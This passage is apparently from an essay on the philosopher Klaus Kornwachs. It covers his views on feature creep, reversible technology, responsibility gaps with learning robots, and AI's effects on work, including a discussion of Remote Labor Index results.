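He uses a letter scale to show how functions accumulate. The first version has a spring and a pointer. The second measures the weight electrically, the third also calculates the postage, and the fourth debits the postage from an account. By his count, the user's choices grow from one to four, then eight, then sixteen.

Kornwachs's rule of thumb is that 30 per cent of the effort satisfies 70 per cent of the wishes, and the other 70 per cent of the effort satisfies the remaining 30 per cent. Per unit of effort, the first part satisfies about 5.4 times as many wishes as the second, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4. This seems to give a firm good reason to stop early.

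Firms keep adding functions partly because chips and software have made them cheap. Kornwachs also blames the way developers are rewarded. Their prizes, promotions and praise come from colleagues and the marketing department, and they get their idea of the user from colleagues too. Customers can't easily correct this, because when every device on the market has more functions than a buyer wants, he may still pay for all of them to get the ones he needs. The manufacturer then takes the sale as proof that people wanted every function. Some buyers do, because a device with many functions is a status symbol and owning it can feel like mastering it.

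Kornwachs's figures for early car telephones are weaker evidence for his case than the alarm clock, whose extra functions kept the buyers from using the basic one. Making drivers reachable anywhere took 70 per cent of the effort that went into two early German networks, yet only 30 per cent of calls were to the car. But the share of calls doesn't show how much users valued being reachable. A doctor on duty might pay for the telephone just to receive one call a month. Being reachable later became a main reason to carry a phone, and Kornwachs himself writes in the 2010 chapter that functions often develop only in use.

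### Technology that people can take back

In 2011 Kornwachs also listed the qualities he wanted technology to have. It should be simple and affordable, for instance, and people should be free to decide whether to take part in it. The first quality on the list was "reversible", which became the subject of his seminar at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa. According to STIAS's *Philosophy meets technology* (2022), a reversible technology is one that people can take back, switch off, dismantle and, if necessary, replace. His example of something irreversible is a champagne cork, which nobody can restore to its original state.

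Kornwachs distinguishes three degrees of reversibility in technology. A technology is fully reversible if another with better functions replaces it. It is strongly reversible if people can shut it down without much effect on the whole system, because a parallel method is available. Its reversibility is low if they can't phase it out immediately, and his examples are nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

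He proposes adding reversibility to the eight values that the VDI recommends for technology assessment in its guideline 3780: functionality, economy, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. STIAS and one of Kornwachs's slides from 2011 date the list to 1997, but the bibliography of the same slides cites the guideline under 1991, which is the better date for the original.

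The proposal to add reversibility agrees with what Kornwachs had said about the list of values in 2004. He compared the list to a set of axioms. Removing one value ruins the assessment, but anyone may add another that doesn't follow from the rest. It is debatable whether reversibility is independent in this way, because people usually want it for the sake of safety, money or the environment. His own ethics offers a better reason to list it separately. People who can't withdraw a technology have lost part of their power to act responsibly, even if the technology never harms them.

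In the 2010 chapter, Kornwachs had tried to derive something similar from his calculus of rules. He argued that if two things work together, each must also work alone, so it must always be possible to return to the old technology. But he defines "A with B" so that it works whenever at least one of them does. A hybrid car, for example, can move on its electric motor even when its petrol engine is broken. He concedes that he interprets the formulas very freely. The old technology may also have lost its shell, as when an office has a working typewriter but can't buy ribbons.

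Measuring reversibility is harder than naming its degrees. The top degree depends on whether something better exists, so a technology can move up the scale without changing. Withdrawal also has several aspects, including how long it takes, what it costs and what it leaves behind. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, a few months after the seminar and more than twenty years after the government and the operators first agreed on a phase-out. The country could slowly give up the electricity but can't undo the waste, and a single label for reversibility hides that difference.

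The cost is easy to state in principle. Let c be the extra cost of making a technology reversible, p the probability that people will want to withdraw it, and S what they would then save. On economic grounds alone, reversibility pays if

p × S > c

The owner of a wind farm can estimate all three. But reversibility matters most when a technology has unforeseen side effects, and Kornwachs himself says that no one can give a probability for those. Someone would have to decide how much to spend on protection against them, and STIAS reports no figures from him.

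Kornwachs hopes that reversible technologies will make society less complex. That may be true of devices that are easy to dismantle, but his second degree of reversibility requires a parallel method, which suggests more complexity. A hospital that keeps paper records in case its computers fail has to maintain two systems and train its staff in both. Kornwachs does recognise the problem of timing. He says that a country that gives up one energy source quickly must expand another in time, and he thinks the late and poorly digitised expansion of renewables was probably one cause of Europe's energy crisis.

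### Textbooks and reception

Kornwachs brought these subjects to a wider public in two textbooks, *Philosophie der Technik* (2013), a short introduction for general readers, and *Philosophie für Ingenieure* (2014), for engineers. In his 2018 lecture, he says that philosophy has no added value that a firm could calculate, but that it should accompany the whole development of a product. He wants engineers to ask who wants a function, whose interests are behind it, and whether they would give the product to their own children.

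Colleagues honoured him with a festschrift, *Technik denken* (2018) ("Thinking technology"), which the academic publisher Steiner published in its philosophy series. It has the same main title as the Konstanz lecture series in which he spoke that June. Contributors to a festschrift don't necessarily agree with the person they honour.

Scholars at Cottbus examined the theory of rules more closely. M. Harz wrote a dissertation there in 2007 on the logic of technological effectiveness, and Kornwachs relied on it heavily for his calculus. By contrast, Thomas Zoglauer, his provisional successor, placed the laws of natural science at the core of technology. Kornwachs reported in 1998 that Bunge's separation of laws from rules still irritated engineers whenever it came up.

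## What does he say about robots, AI and work?

Kornwachs wants engineers to leave other people able to act responsibly. Robots that choose their own movements make this harder, because it may be unclear who should answer for what they do. He discussed this problem in "Smart Robots – Smart Ethics?", a 2019 article in *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, a German journal on data protection and data security.

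Germany's data protection authorities had recently met at Hambach Castle and issued a declaration on AI. As Tinnefeld and Buchner (2019) report in *Recht und Ethik im digitalen Zeitalter*, the editorial of the same issue, the authorities called on users of AI to respect human dignity and people's right to control their own data, to avoid discrimination, and to make clear who is responsible for what. Kornwachs's article concerns cases in which nobody may be able to say who is responsible.

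### How a responsibility gap arises

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He started from the ordinary practice of blaming a maker or operator who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that nobody wrote. Its makers then can't foresee what it will do, and its operators may be unable to step in. The machine can't be held responsible either.

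According to Tinnefeld and Buchner, Kornwachs finds that smart robots can open gaps in responsibility. It may become impossible to identify a responsible person, for instance when nobody can control the system once it has started. This fits his general view that people answer for what they have freely chosen. Suppose a hospital robot carries meals and learns shortcuts from the traffic in the corridors. It takes a ramp it has never used and knocks over a patient. The programmer wrote the learning procedure but not the shortcut, and the nurse who sent the robot off could not call it back, so neither of them chose the collision.

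The gap only arises, though, if the machine is unpredictable as well as beyond control. An archer can't control an arrow in flight, but everyone still blames the archer if it hits a passer-by, because arrows go roughly where people aim them.

It also matters why nobody can say who is responsible. If the hospital kept no record of who changed the robot's settings, better records would solve the problem. There is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense only if, even with complete records, nobody involved knew enough or had enough control to deserve blame.

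The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn gives a milder definition in *Roboterethik* (2019), a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In it, neither the programmers nor the users can bear full responsibility, which leaves open whether they could bear it together. If the programmer tested too little and the hospital ignored two earlier near misses, each is partly to blame, and together they may be fully responsible for the accident.

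### Assigning responsibility in advance

A critic can answer that whoever releases a robot knowing that nobody can predict or stop it has risked other people's safety, and can be held responsible for that decision even if the accident itself was unexpected. Lawmakers have long treated cars this way. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally owes compensation to the people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles also requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle while it is on the road. Under a 2024 European directive, software makers are liable for harm from defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, even without proof of fault.

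Stefan Hügel (2020), writing for a German association of computer professionals, asks who is responsible for such a system: the designer, the technician who maintains and runs it, the engineer who built it, or the management of the company they all work for. His list suggests that the usual problem is too many candidates, each of whom can blame the next. A law can prevent this by choosing one of them in advance, most simply the company.

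This is a good answer to who pays, but a weaker one to who deserves blame, since a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Legal rules can also direct the blame at the wrong person. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking for the tests. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. There was no responsibility gap, because she was at fault, but she had the least influence on how the car worked.

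Kornwachs's concern with rules that people settle before AI goes into use seems most useful here. Tinnefeld and Buchner write that he deals intensively with the ethically defensible ground rules for this period. His principle of preserving the conditions for responsible action suggests that such rules would have to ensure that a person who answers for a robot knows enough to judge it, is free to refuse to start it, and has the power to stop it, which she lacks if she would lose her job for doing so.

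Misselhorn's guidelines for robots are similar. Robots should promote people's self-determination and should not decide about life and death, and people should always keep control and take responsibility. Taken literally, the demand for constant control goes too far. An airbag inflates within a fraction of a second, and an implanted defibrillator gives its shock without anyone's approval. People accept both because engineers can test in advance how they will behave. A more workable rule would require a dangerous machine either to be under human control during use or to have been shown predictable by thorough testing beforehand.

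Someone also has to enforce such a rule. Hügel accepts that codes of ethics can be useful, but he says they must never replace laws and political decisions, because companies have repeatedly used voluntary commitments to avoid real responsibility. In the hospital, too, the nurse still has no way to call the robot back if the manufacturer merely promises "human oversight" in its code.

### Work beyond the job

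Kornwachs's larger work on AI concerns employment, which he had studied at Fraunhofer in the 1980s. *KI und die Disruption der Arbeit* ("AI and the disruption of work") came out in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The English edition, *AI and the Reinvention of Work*, followed in December 2024. Its title is more hopeful, with "reinvention" replacing "disruption". Both subtitles refer to activity beyond paid employment. The German one is *Tätig jenseits von Job und Routine* (roughly "active beyond job and routine"), and the English one is *From Routine to Meaningful Activity*.

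*Tätig* has a broader meaning than "employed". Someone who looks after a parent or runs a village football club is *tätig* without being employed to do it. If work includes such activity, machines could abolish many jobs without leaving people idle. But people would still need an income, and most get theirs from a job, so any move "beyond the job" also depends on how a society distributes money.

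According to its publisher, Hanser, Kornwachs's book uses scenarios to examine the fields of work in which AI may bring major changes, and compares these changes with earlier upheavals. In Hanser's summary, work will "probably" involve less routine and more creative activity, and employees will define and complete tasks themselves where they once followed rules. Hanser calls this "not a prediction, but a spectrum of possibilities". Because the summary is advertising, it is a better guide to the book's themes than to its arguments.

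His refusal to predict is consistent with his 1994 inaugural lecture, in which he denied that history has laws. A scenario has the form "if these conditions hold, this may follow". For example, if a firm lets its clerks keep the time software saves them, they may use it to help difficult customers. If it dismisses half of them, the rest may do the same routine work faster. The software is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the firm decides. Hanser likewise says that people are not at the mercy of an unstoppable force, because they brought the development about.

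That reassurance needs some care, because "people" here covers very different groups. The clerks in the example did not bring the software into the office, and the firm decides how their time is used. The word "probably" also makes one of the possibilities a mild forecast, which readers can fairly compare with what happens.

### His place in the German debate

Kornwachs usually addresses people who build, buy or regulate technology. The 2019 article reached data protection specialists, and both books on work come from a publisher of technical and management literature. His latest dated publication on AI appears to be the English edition of December 2024, which predates most of the evidence readers would now use to judge it.

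German officials share his view that the outcome is open. According to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026), in November 2026 the government and the Federal Employment Agency saw opportunities for jobs in AI and rejected warnings that it could destroy large numbers of them and perhaps one day make work unnecessary. The government is not a neutral forecaster, but it can affect the outcome, for instance by paying for retraining.

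Hanser's summary stresses earlier upheavals and advises against hastily proclaiming a new age. Melanie Ebener, a psychologist who studies the digitalisation of work, sees a sharper break with the past. She points out that digitalisation has been going on for about sixty years. But in an interview with Tüntsch (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz hat auch in hochqualifizierten Jobs Einstiegsniveau erreicht* ("Artificial intelligence has reached entry level even in highly skilled jobs"), she says that the effects of AI differ drastically from those of earlier developments.

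If she is right, the path from routine to creative work is missing a step. Junior lawyers learn to judge contracts by reading hundreds of routine ones, and junior programmers learn by fixing small bugs. An employer who gives these tasks to software saves money now but may have no experienced staff to promote in ten years. Firms could train beginners on tasks that a machine would do more cheaply, but each has a reason to let its competitors pay for the training.

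Ebener also observes that work keeps getting faster and that expectations rise with the speed, which could limit the time left for more meaningful activity. An employee who can draft a report in an hour instead of a day may gain seven hours for thinking, or the boss may now expect eight reports a day.

### Does AI stop at routine work?

In the outlook in Hanser's summary, machines take over routine work and people keep most of the creative work, which implies a limit on AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation, and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and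 Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and within months the 2.5 per cent was no longer a good guide to whether AI could do such projects. Few people would describe game design or film animation as routine work, so creative work is less protected from AI than the summary suggests.

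A simple calculation shows what the change means for a client. Let H be the price of hiring a professional, p the probability that the AI's result is good enough, and c the cost of running the AI and checking its work. If the client tries the AI first and hires the professional only when it fails, the expected cost is c + (1 − p)H. This is cheaper than hiring the professional straight away if

c < p × H

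On a 600-dollar project, the client in 2025 could spend at most 15 dollars on an AI attempt, which hardly pays for a careful check of the result. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the limit is about 248 dollars. It then makes sense to try the AI first on many projects, even though it still fails on most of them. Somebody also has to check the AI's drafts, and doing that all day could become a new kind of routine work.

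The index is compatible with a narrower version of the claim. Its projects come with a brief, whereas a practising architect spends many hours finding out what the client wants and persuading the client to give up part of it. Hanser's phrase about "defining" tasks points to this side of work, and a high score on finished projects is weak evidence of skill at it. An overall score also doesn't show whether the agents failed more often on the creative projects than on the others.

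Kornwachs's theory of information holds that machines react to messages but only minds understand them. This suggests another limit, which no such score could measure, because an agent could complete every project in the index without understanding any of them. But if an agent can do that, its lack of understanding won't protect anyone's job, since clients pay for the finished animation.

### Limits that people set

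Hanser says readers of the book will learn where AI can overcome human limits and where "we need to set limits for ourselves". The second kind of limit is about what people should allow, so it remains even if AI performs better. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them.

The EU's AI Act already sets such a limit. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that these systems were reliable and objected to the power the systems give employers over employees. More accurate software would address only the first concern, and it might give employees more reason to object.

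How well a robot performs still affects what people lose when its use is limited. If a hospital's robot delivered medicines with fewer errors than the staff, banning it would harm patients, and defenders of the ban would have to justify that harm. Even then, Kornwachs's question from 2019 would remain, because a lower error rate doesn't settle who must answer for the remaining errors or who can switch the robot off.
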